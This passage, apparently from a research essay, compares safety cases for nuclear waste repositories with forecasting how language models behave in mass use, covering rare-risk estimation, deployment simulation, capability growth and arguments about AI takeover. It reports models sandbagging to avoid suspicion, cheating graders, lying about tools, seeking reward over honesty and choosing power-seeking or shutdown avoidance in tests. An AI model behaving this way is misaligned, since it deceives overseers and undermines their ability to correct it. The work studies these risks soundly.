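The imbalance arises because one of the results would be very unlikely if the claim were true, but either could occur if it were false. False alarms reduce this imbalance, as they do for sensors underground. With a 10% chance of falsely detecting young water, a detection would lower confidence only to 64%. The failure to reproduce the chlorine-36 results matters so much because refuting a claim requires a reliable measurement, just as confirming one does.

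For observations to overturn the model, the failure mode must also already be active. Water was entering the trenches at Maxey Flats and pressure was building up at In Salah from the first years. Erosion of the buffer by meltwater can't be observed yet because it hasn't started.

When a prediction fails, the source of the error may not be obvious. It could lie in the main idea, in one of the many supporting assumptions, or in the sensor. Modellers can make an honest repair, as the Madrid modellers did when they added a new process, but they can also keep making adjustments indefinitely to rescue a favourite concept. A developer can limit such rescues by stating beforehand which result would make it abandon the concept instead of adjusting it.

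The value of a refutation depends on what people can still do about it. At Yucca Mountain, the evidence of fast-moving water came before any waste was stored there, so the Department of Energy had time to revise its calculations. At In Salah, the operators could stop injecting carbon dioxide, but what they had already injected stayed underground. At Asse, the drums of waste had been underground for at least a decade when the brine appeared. A 2013 German law calls for retrieving the drums, but this had not begun by 2026, and brine is still flowing in.

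## From AI test samples to behaviour in mass use

Claims about AI systems seldom take as long to confirm as claims about ice sheets. A developer may test a language model, an AI system that writes text, on a few thousand questions before release, and the public may then send it billions of requests. Predicting behaviour in mass use from these tests is easiest when the model stays the same and people use it for the same things as in the tests, only far more often.

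Even so, a clean test proves little about mass use. If 10,000 test questions produce no bad answer, the 3/n bound still allows about 3 bad answers in 10,000, or 300,000 in a billion requests. To bring the bound down to one in a billion, the developer would need to test three billion questions without a bad answer. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) imagine a chatbot that wrongly complies with one request in a hundred million. A test of a million requests has a 99% chance of missing the problem, but over ten billion requests in use, the chatbot would wrongly comply about a hundred times.

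Running billions of tests on every new model would cost too much, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each test than whether the model passed.

### How close a safe answer came to being a bad one

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, usually choosing each at random according to probabilities it has calculated. The same question can therefore get a refusal 9,999 times and a dangerous answer once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a given query produces an unwanted behaviour the query's elicitation probability. Every query has one, even if the behaviour has never appeared. There is no similar measure for an intact canister, because it gives almost no sign of how close it is to leaking.

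Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that testing one answer per request can miss harmful answers that a model sometimes gives. They put 313 harmful requests to five small models without trying to trick them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

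Another AI model judged the answers, and its mistakes also add up over 10,000 samples. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, false alarms alone would produce at least one "harmful" answer for 63% of requests. But it flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of requests to another model, Olmo-3-7B, so a false-alarm rate that was the same for both models can't explain most of Llama's 74%.

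### Extending the line

Jones and colleagues use the queries that came closest to failure to forecast the worst query in a much larger set:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one estimate S, the share of all queries that would score higher.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
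5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score there back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three patterns. The method assumes the Gumbel pattern, in which ln S is nearly a straight line for high scores, so −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In the invented example below, it shrinks by a third.

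| Number of queries | Elicitation probability that about one query exceeds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | forecast |

A developer who asked each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no bad answer. But the forecast is that a million queries would include one that gets a bad answer about once in 15 attempts.

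Queries that each carry little risk can together make a bad answer very likely. If 500,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one is 99%. The method therefore forecasts this combined risk as well as the risk from the worst query. It also forecasts the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds any chosen threshold.

### How good the forecasts were

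Jones and colleagues first tested requests for instructions on making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. Another AI model wrote the requests. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models and their base models.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these misses were small in absolute terms, but a safety claim about billions of requests depends on tiny probabilities. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

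To save time, these experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence containing the instructions. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telling keyword, with an average error of only a factor of about 1.5.

The team also tested whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a business gives a model before any user arrives. When no system prompt in the test had made the bad choice the more likely one, the forecast of its highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. The questions were multiple choice, and a model may act differently when carrying out a real task.

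The forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test sample. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries because that needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude, twice as many as they tested. As with the rate laws for copper, the data can't show that the line stays straight beyond the tested range.

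The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because the researchers drew both from the same pool.

### A kind of question the test lacked

Even a random sample from the right population can miss rare cases. In an experiment by Schwarzer and Niekum, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were unusually effective attacks. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, the line fitted to it reflects only the ordinary prompts, and the forecast is too low. A pilot repository with 30 canisters can miss a rare bad hole for the same reason.

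They found the same bias with real prompts. Using messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, they forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, although the deployment set was only eight times larger than the test set.

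To fix this, they changed the model instead of the forecasting method. They trained it on many simulated pairs of test and deployment sets, penalising it whenever the line missed the worst deployment scores. In the password experiment, this cut the squared forecast error about sixtyfold and made leaks much rarer.

Training a model to lower a risk score can make the score unreliable. Their score covered only the first part of each reply, so the model might have learned to reveal the password later in the reply. They checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger model and found 388 leaks before training and none after. But they tested only the kinds of prompt used in training, so neither the training nor the forecast would cover other kinds.

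### Sampling from a model made unsafe

To measure a probability of 1 in 10,000 directly, a researcher needs tens of thousands of answers to a single question. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce that number. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered model, and correct for the alteration by giving each harmful answer the weight

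weight = P(answer | original model) ÷ P(answer | altered model)

If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer half the time and the original would give it once in 20,000 attempts, each occurrence gets a weight of 1/10,000. Harmless answers get a weight of zero. The average weight over all samples estimates how often the original model would give a harmful answer.

The results matched those from direct sampling and required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The comparison used 10,000 direct samples per question, so it can't confirm the lowest estimates, some of which were below one in a billion.

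A method that needs less compute let the team test how much the wording of a question matters. They had another model write 25 innocent rewordings of each request. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. A test that asks each question in only one way can therefore miss most of the risk, even if it covers every topic.

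Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rewordings to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. But this was an easy test, because the random split put versions of the same 309 questions in both parts.

Importance sampling needs access to the model's internals and a suitable altered model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the altered model by sampling from the original and repeatedly shifting computation towards partial answers that seem likely to turn bad. These methods reduce the computation needed to measure the risk of a bad answer to a given question, but developers can't use them to predict which questions people will ask.

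### Replaying real conversations

Developers have a large record of what people ask, and OpenAI has used it to build difficult tests from conversations in which earlier models did badly. These tests help find weaknesses, but they greatly overstate how often a model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking failed 21% of the difficult harassment tests. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, forecast that 0.0466% of replies in ordinary conversations would break the harassment policy, a rate about 450 times lower.

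In the earlier report on GPT-5.1, OpenAI paired its difficult tests with measurements of live use. These measurements can detect changes in how people use a model, but they can only be made after release. The GPT-5.4 forecast came from a newer method called deployment simulation, which *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail.

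OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations and removes identifying information. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Other AI models act as graders, using fixed instructions to measure how often each known kind occurs, and that rate is the forecast. After release, the same graders assess real conversations with the new model.

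The forecasts apply to only part of ChatGPT's traffic. The sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it leaves out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and use through other companies' software.

### Twenty forecasts for GPT-5.4

The team forecast the rates of 20 behaviours, using about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2. The table gives 11 of them, in cases per 100,000 replies.

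| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
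| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The simulation predicted almost exactly how much lying about tools would increase, even though the rate more than tripled. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a sharp fall, but the rate tripled.

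All five forecasts that missed by more than a factor of two were too low. Underestimates are the more dangerous error in a release decision, but the error factor treats high and low forecasts alike. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score that would suit release decisions better, because it can penalise underestimates more heavily while still rewarding forecasters for giving their true estimate.

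OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, including forecasts made in hindsight for earlier models. For disallowed content whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 using the difficult tests.

The simulation had more trouble beating the forecast that nothing would change. It did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, and on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but it did not beat that forecast on the average score the team chose beforehand. That score depends mostly on common behaviours. The simulation's loss on fabricated facts was more than 70 times its gain on extremism, so the average barely reflects how well it predicts rare and serious harms.

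### How far in advance

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts publicly in early March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The table shows the later forecasts. Nobody could have fitted them to the results, but they came too late to inform OpenAI's decision to release the model.

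The March forecasts were less successful. Overall they did no better than assuming no change, and their advantage over the difficult tests could easily have been chance (p = 0.13). The April forecasts' advantage looked convincing at first (p = 0.006), but it weakened when the team corrected a mistake that had handicapped the difficult tests (p = 0.047). If the system card and the later study counted harassment in the same way, the revised harassment forecast of 37 per 100,000 was further from the actual 63 than the published forecast of about 47.

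This is still a much better record of prediction than any repository model can have for its long-term results. OpenAI stated numbers, fixed the scoring rule, measured the outcome within weeks and published its misses. It repeated the estimates for GPT-5.5 and can do the same with each release. After ten releases, outsiders would know how much to trust the method.

To find the source of the errors, the team had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages again in the simulation. Several of the largest errors remained, so they must have come from differences between the simulated and real environments rather than from a change in what people asked. If the simulation had matched the real environment exactly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team says it has since fixed the most likely cause, which later forecasts can confirm.

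A forecast can match the measured outcome even when both are wrong, because both rely on the same graders. If the graders miss a kind of deception before release, they will miss it afterwards too. When grading for misaligned behaviour, they also read the model's written reasoning, which may become less revealing. OpenAI reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. New human checks of a sample of conversations would help show whether the graders still work.

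### What the sample is too small to find

According to a test the team ran afterwards, the automated audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 reached users. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. The team had calculated that such an audit should catch any new behaviour that occurs more than about once in 35,000 replies, provided it detects any behaviour that appears at least ten times. A behaviour just below that rate could still occur more than 28,000 times in a billion replies.

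The forecasts can't measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, or 5,000 in a billion. Below that rate, a developer needs methods such as importance sampling or Jones and colleagues' line. Nobody has yet checked a combination of the two against real use on this scale. Williams and colleagues suggest starting from real conversations, oversampling the risky ones and correcting for the oversampling afterwards.

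Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so the team also tested the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. People's use of chatbots had changed since WildChat was collected, which made this a harder test than using last month's traffic, and the modest loss of accuracy suggests that the method tolerates some change. However, WildChat's conversations came from ChatGPT users, so they may work less well for testing other companies' models.

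### Agents and their tools

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools to read files, run programs or send messages. Replaying this work is difficult because the files and websites have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI's solution is to have another AI model imitate the tools. The team tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by its own employees. When the imitating model had little information, the imitation was poor, and a model asked to pick the real recording from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the imitating model the original recording, a copy of the code from the right date, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to look things up. With these, the simulated recording was chosen 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

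When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks in this environment, it misbehaved about as often as it had in reality. This is good evidence that the environment can predict misbehaviour rates on tasks similar to the originals. But the original recording helps the imitator less when a new model takes different steps from those recorded, which is also when a forecast is most needed.

### More requests and different ones

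Several limits on testing a nuclear waste repository do not apply to AI models. GPT-5.4's real rates came from about 700,000 conversations over two weeks, whereas Onkalo will receive 3,300 canisters in a century. Developers can repeat a conversation thousands of times, change one word, or give it to another model, but nobody can repeat a canister's first thousand years. Forecasters also learn quickly when they are wrong. A few weeks of data can support a rough numerical claim about much wider use for behaviours that occur at least once in 100,000 replies in ordinary chat.

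The claim weakens when the requests change. New users ask new questions, and some users look for weaknesses. A trick that accounts for one request in a hundred million today may be common next week if someone posts it online. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who did not adapt. Williams and colleagues found that, even without deliberate attacks, the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next.

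New tools are harder still, because no past conversation shows how a model will use a tool that did not exist at the time. Rare combinations of circumstances are also hard to catch in testing. If a failure requires three independent conditions, each present in one request in a thousand, it will occur about once in a billion requests. A million random tests would have a 0.1% chance of including it, and testing each condition separately would show nothing wrong.

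Small risks add up over long tasks. If an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step, a 500-step task has about a 0.5% chance of including a harmful act. That calculation assumes the steps are independent, but an agent that makes a mistake in step 40 may spend the next hundred steps building on it or hiding it. To measure how steps affect each other, developers need to sample whole tasks, and a record of a million steps contains only 2,000 500-step tasks.

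## From the AI systems tested to more capable ones

A developer that forecasts how an unchanged model will behave in mass use can check the forecast within weeks. A more capable successor is harder to forecast, because nobody can sample its behaviour until it exists. It may also be able to do things no earlier model could, such as copy itself to computers its developer doesn't control. The clean record of those earlier models is weak evidence that the successor won't do so.

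Safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants usually concern a fixed design with known failure modes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI developers discover a model's abilities only after training it, and that its behaviour can change qualitatively with scale.

### Ten times longer in a year

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures their ability by time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the horizon on mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold a year. The best public models reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

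The pace was slower from 2019 to 2025, with a doubling time of about seven months (METR, 2026). The table projects both rates forward from today's 27 hours.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon in one year | Horizon in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 89 hours | 290 hours |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 270 hours | 2,700 hours |

A full-time employee works roughly 2,000 hours a year. If the faster trend continued for two years, the successors to models that developers had tested on tasks of a few days would be doing more than a year's work at a time.

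METR's time horizons are uncertain. As of January 2026, METR had measured how long humans take on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in these human times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

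Forecasters have struggled with this noise. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March she thought this was much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, compared with 5 hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour figure. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

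A more serious objection is that benchmarks overstate what models can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's, and the gap is growing. If Naam is right, useful ability is rising more slowly than the METR trend implies. But even at the old seven-month doubling time, a year-long safety study would describe models with less than a third of the horizon of the latest ones.

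### Before and after

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI will eventually become capable enough that an attempt to take control from humans could succeed. They argue that safety shown before that point, when such an attempt would fail, does not carry over to the time after it.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) divides the book's wider case into four claims: current techniques can produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people; its goals will not be compatible with human survival; it could overpower human oversight; and the first lethal failure would be final, with no usable warning beforehand.

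The before-and-after argument mainly supports the last of these claims. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Before the break, developers can retrain or switch off a model that tries to take control.
2. A model with dangerous goals that understands this has a reason to behave well, and one that doesn't understand it lacks the ability to do much harm.
3. A model with safe goals also behaves well, so good behaviour doesn't distinguish the two.
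4. After the break they behave differently, but by then nobody can correct the dangerous one.

Good behaviour before the break has a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning that it is about as likely in a system that will become unsafe as in one that will stay safe. The same is true of repositories. Before meltwater arrives, clay that will erode in it gives the same readings as clay that won't.

The argument doesn't depend on deception. Training might give a model the goal of making software tests pass. As long as writing good code is the easiest way to do that, the model writes good code. Once it can alter the tests, it has an easier way, although its goal hasn't changed and it never hid anything.

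### Small steps and early warnings

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has long debated these questions with Yudkowsky, accepted in 2022 that developers must get the first critical attempt right, but argued that they can learn something useful from earlier failures. This distinction matters because, under step 4, developers cannot repeat the last test but still have many earlier ones.

Capability rises in small steps, so safety evidence has to carry over only from each model to a slightly better one, rather than from today's models straight to superintelligence. This is a reason for optimism, but small steps don't reduce the total risk by themselves. The chance that the evidence fails to carry over at least once is 18% over ten steps with a 2% chance of failure each, and still 18% over twenty steps with a 1% chance each.

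Increasing capability in small steps gives people a chance to fail and recover. If ability rises gradually, so does a dangerous model's chance of taking control. If the model tried as soon as it had a 10% chance, nine attempts in ten would fail and warn people, compared with only one in a hundred if it waited for a 99% chance. But waiting is also risky for the model, because its developer may soon replace it with a successor that has different goals, and that risk could lead it to try at poor odds.

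Developers can also study one generation's failures, change how they train the next, and use older models they trust to watch newer ones. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot with OpenAI in which six outside evaluators will spend four months assessing models throughout training and internal use. The time horizon doubles in slightly less than four months, so the models may be considerably more capable by the time the evaluators finish.

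Learning also takes time, and AI is shortening the time available. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the speed-up probably comes from AI doing research. AI could also speed up safety research, but there is little sign yet that it can design good tests. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to devise new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

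The best evidence for the optimists is that some failures have already appeared in weaker form. A report by Anthropic describes a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Developers caught this while it could do little damage. Yudkowsky and Soares could cite the same case against the optimists, since developers would not have caught a model that concealed its cheating more skilfully.

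The disagreement comes down to a few assumptions about what happens near the break.

| | Yudkowsky and Soares must assume | Their critics must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Early attempts | Dangerous models rarely make any that people notice | Some models try too soon and fail visibly |
| Repairs | Training removes the visible symptom but leaves the cause | Developers can find and remove the cause |
| Pace | The break arrives before the repairs are ready | The repairs are ready first |
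| Consequences | The first failure after the break is final | The failures that occur leave people able to respond |

The critics' argument requires all four of their assumptions to hold for the models that matter most. The critics have some evidence for the first assumption and much less for the second.

### What a record of behaviour leaves open

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how far an observer can predict an AI's choices in a new environment from its choices in an old one. They assume that the AI has a world model (an internal picture of what causes what) and picks the action the model predicts will turn out best. They also assume that the AI is right about the effects of its actions in the old environment, and that the observer can see what the AI is trying to achieve.

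In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. The observer knows each patient's blood pressure, treatment and outcome. Some patients then start taking a second drug that gives everyone who takes it healthy blood pressure. Which treatment will the AI choose for these patients?

The table shows two world models that both fit the record exactly. It divides patients into five equally common groups that the observer cannot tell apart. Each entry shows whether the patient recovers on A and then on B.

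| Group | Blood pressure before the drug | Without the drug, in both models | With the drug, first model | With the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | healthy | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | poor | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | poor | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | healthy | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | poor | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Recovery rate | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

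An AI with the first world model will choose B for patients on the drug, and one with the second will choose A. The two models make the same predictions for every patient not on the drug, so a longer record of such patients would not distinguish between them.

The record still limits what the AI can believe. The drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already healthy. All of them recover on B and half of them on A. For the other 60%, the recovery rate once they take the drug could be anything from 0% to 100% on either treatment. The overall recovery rate is therefore between 40% and 100% with B, and between 20% and 80% with A. B could be anywhere from 40 percentage points worse than A to 80 points better.

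To rule out A, the observer needs the lowest possible rate for B to be above the highest possible rate for A. In this simple setting the condition is

bp > ap + (1 − p)

where p is the share of the record in which the new condition already held, and a and b are the success rates of A and B in that share. In the example, p is 0.4, a is 0.5 and b is 1, so the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.8. With the same success rates, p would have to exceed two-thirds. Even if B had always worked and A never had, the new condition would have to appear in more than half of the record. For an opportunity that no model has ever had, p is zero, and past behaviour alone rules out nothing.

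Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the observer knows only that something in the environment has changed, and not how, no record can exclude any choice. They show that the range narrows if the observer has records from several environments or knows which causes are at work, and widens if the AI is pursuing a proxy, meaning a goal that usually goes along with the intended one. If the AI counts at least 90% of real recoveries as successes, and nothing more is known about its proxy, it could judge B to be as much as 64 points worse than A, instead of 40.

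This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's point that good behaviour without an opportunity doesn't determine behaviour with one, but not their prediction that the behaviour will be bad. The bounds cover every world model that fits the record, however strange, and don't indicate which ones training is likely to produce. Confidence about that has to come from knowledge of how the system works, as with the copper canister. Bellot and colleagues see their result as a reason to design or infer AI systems' world models instead of relying on behaviour.

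Developers can also try to raise p by staging the opportunity, for instance by making escape appear possible. This helps only if the model doesn't recognise the test.

### Erratic or consistent failures

Which failures should developers expect from more capable models? Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, distinguish consistent pursuit of the wrong outcome from plain erratic behaviour. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

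error = bias² + variance

Incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it measures how much of a model's error comes from scatter in its answers rather than from bias. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has zero incoherence, because its error is all bias.

On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, models became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. This was not only because harder questions take longer. Longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate.

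Model size had a mixed effect. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models' errors were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the goal before they learned to pursue it reliably.

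Incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, can rise even as models improve. If a small model has an error of 40, of which 20 is variance, and a larger one has an error of 10, of which 8 is variance, incoherence rises from 50% to 80% while variance falls from 20 to 8.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a hidden goal. That would make them easier to find by testing, because erratic failures appear when people repeat a test often enough. Averaging several answers also reduces variance, though an agent can't average actions it can't undo.

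The conclusion is weaker for the models in dispute. The study used models from 2025, on tasks with a clear correct result. The researchers warn that if developers specify the goal badly, bias could come to dominate as models become more capable. Larger models also became more coherent on easy tasks, and tasks that are hard for today's models will be easy for later ones. Incoherence might spoil an attempt to take control if doing so is still very hard for the first model that could manage it, but it might not if capability by then far exceeds what the task requires.

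### Reward-seeking over one training run

Developers often improve models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model trained this way may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second tendency reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two kinds of model act identically, so a good test score is equally likely from either and has a likelihood ratio of 1.

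To distinguish models that follow their developers from those that seek reward, the researchers changed what copies of a model believed by training them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and another learned the reverse. The first copy should be more honest if the model follows its developers, and the second if it seeks reward. Teaching the beliefs through training instead of the prompt also made the models less likely to treat the conflict as a test.

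The team first tested the method on models they had trained to please one particular authority, and the method correctly identified that authority. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. In one task, a model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could finish only by breaking that promise.

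| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards completion | Broke it when told the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would earn reward. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on trivial matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Their responses to conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little, so it is less likely that they had simply become more responsive to any new belief.

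The o3 finding still comes from one run, on a model that OpenAI released in April 2025, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after a similar kind of training. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the finding for o3, but the evidence doesn't yet show that reinforcement learning generally increases reward-seeking.

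A general law would need to explain why a trait spreads. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 3 December 2026) offers a mathematical framework for this. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

Suppose, for example, that a model gets 100,000 practice attempts. A trick that works in only one environment has 10,000 chances to earn reward if the attempts are spread evenly over 10 environments, but only 100 if they are spread over 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards can help in all 100,000 attempts either way, so the added variety increases its advantage over the trick a hundredfold.

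But doing what the user intended is also a general strategy, so it gains the same advantage. Variety alone therefore doesn't determine whether training produces an honest model or a reward-seeker. That depends on how often the grader rewards something its designers didn't intend, and whether anyone notices. Developers who train on thousands of new environments need to check the graders as well as the models.

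### Trends that turn round

A measured trend can also reverse. In 2022, researchers launched the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find tasks on which language models got worse as they grew. Eleven tasks won prizes. Later that year, Wei and colleagues at Google tried the tasks on a model trained with about five times as much compute as those in the competition. Performance still declined steadily on only four of the eleven. On six, it fell with size and then rose again.

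One of the winning tasks, called hindsight neglect, asked whether someone had been right to take a bet. The correct answer depended on the odds, but the worked examples in the prompt also fitted a simpler rule, that a bet was right only if it won. Successive models did worse until GPT-4, which got nearly every question right. Middle-sized models had plausibly become good enough to pick up the simpler rule, but not to see why it was wrong.

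Current models are far outside the range those contests covered. More recent work looks for similar reversals within a single model, and Hägele and colleagues cite several 2025 studies in which longer reasoning made answers worse. The older results are still a reason not to extrapolate a straight line from three or four model sizes, whether the trend is up or down.

Cheating may be a newer example. Højmark and colleagues report that in tests before its release in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had evaluated with its standard set-up. Someone extrapolating from that summer would have expected later models to cheat more. But by December, a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) had found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

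Developers may have removed the cause of the cheating, or the models may have learned that graders now penalise it. Either would lower the measured rate, but only removing the cause should also reduce cheating where there is no grader. Repeating the experiment with contrasting beliefs on the new models would help to show which happened.

### Fine-tuning for a preview

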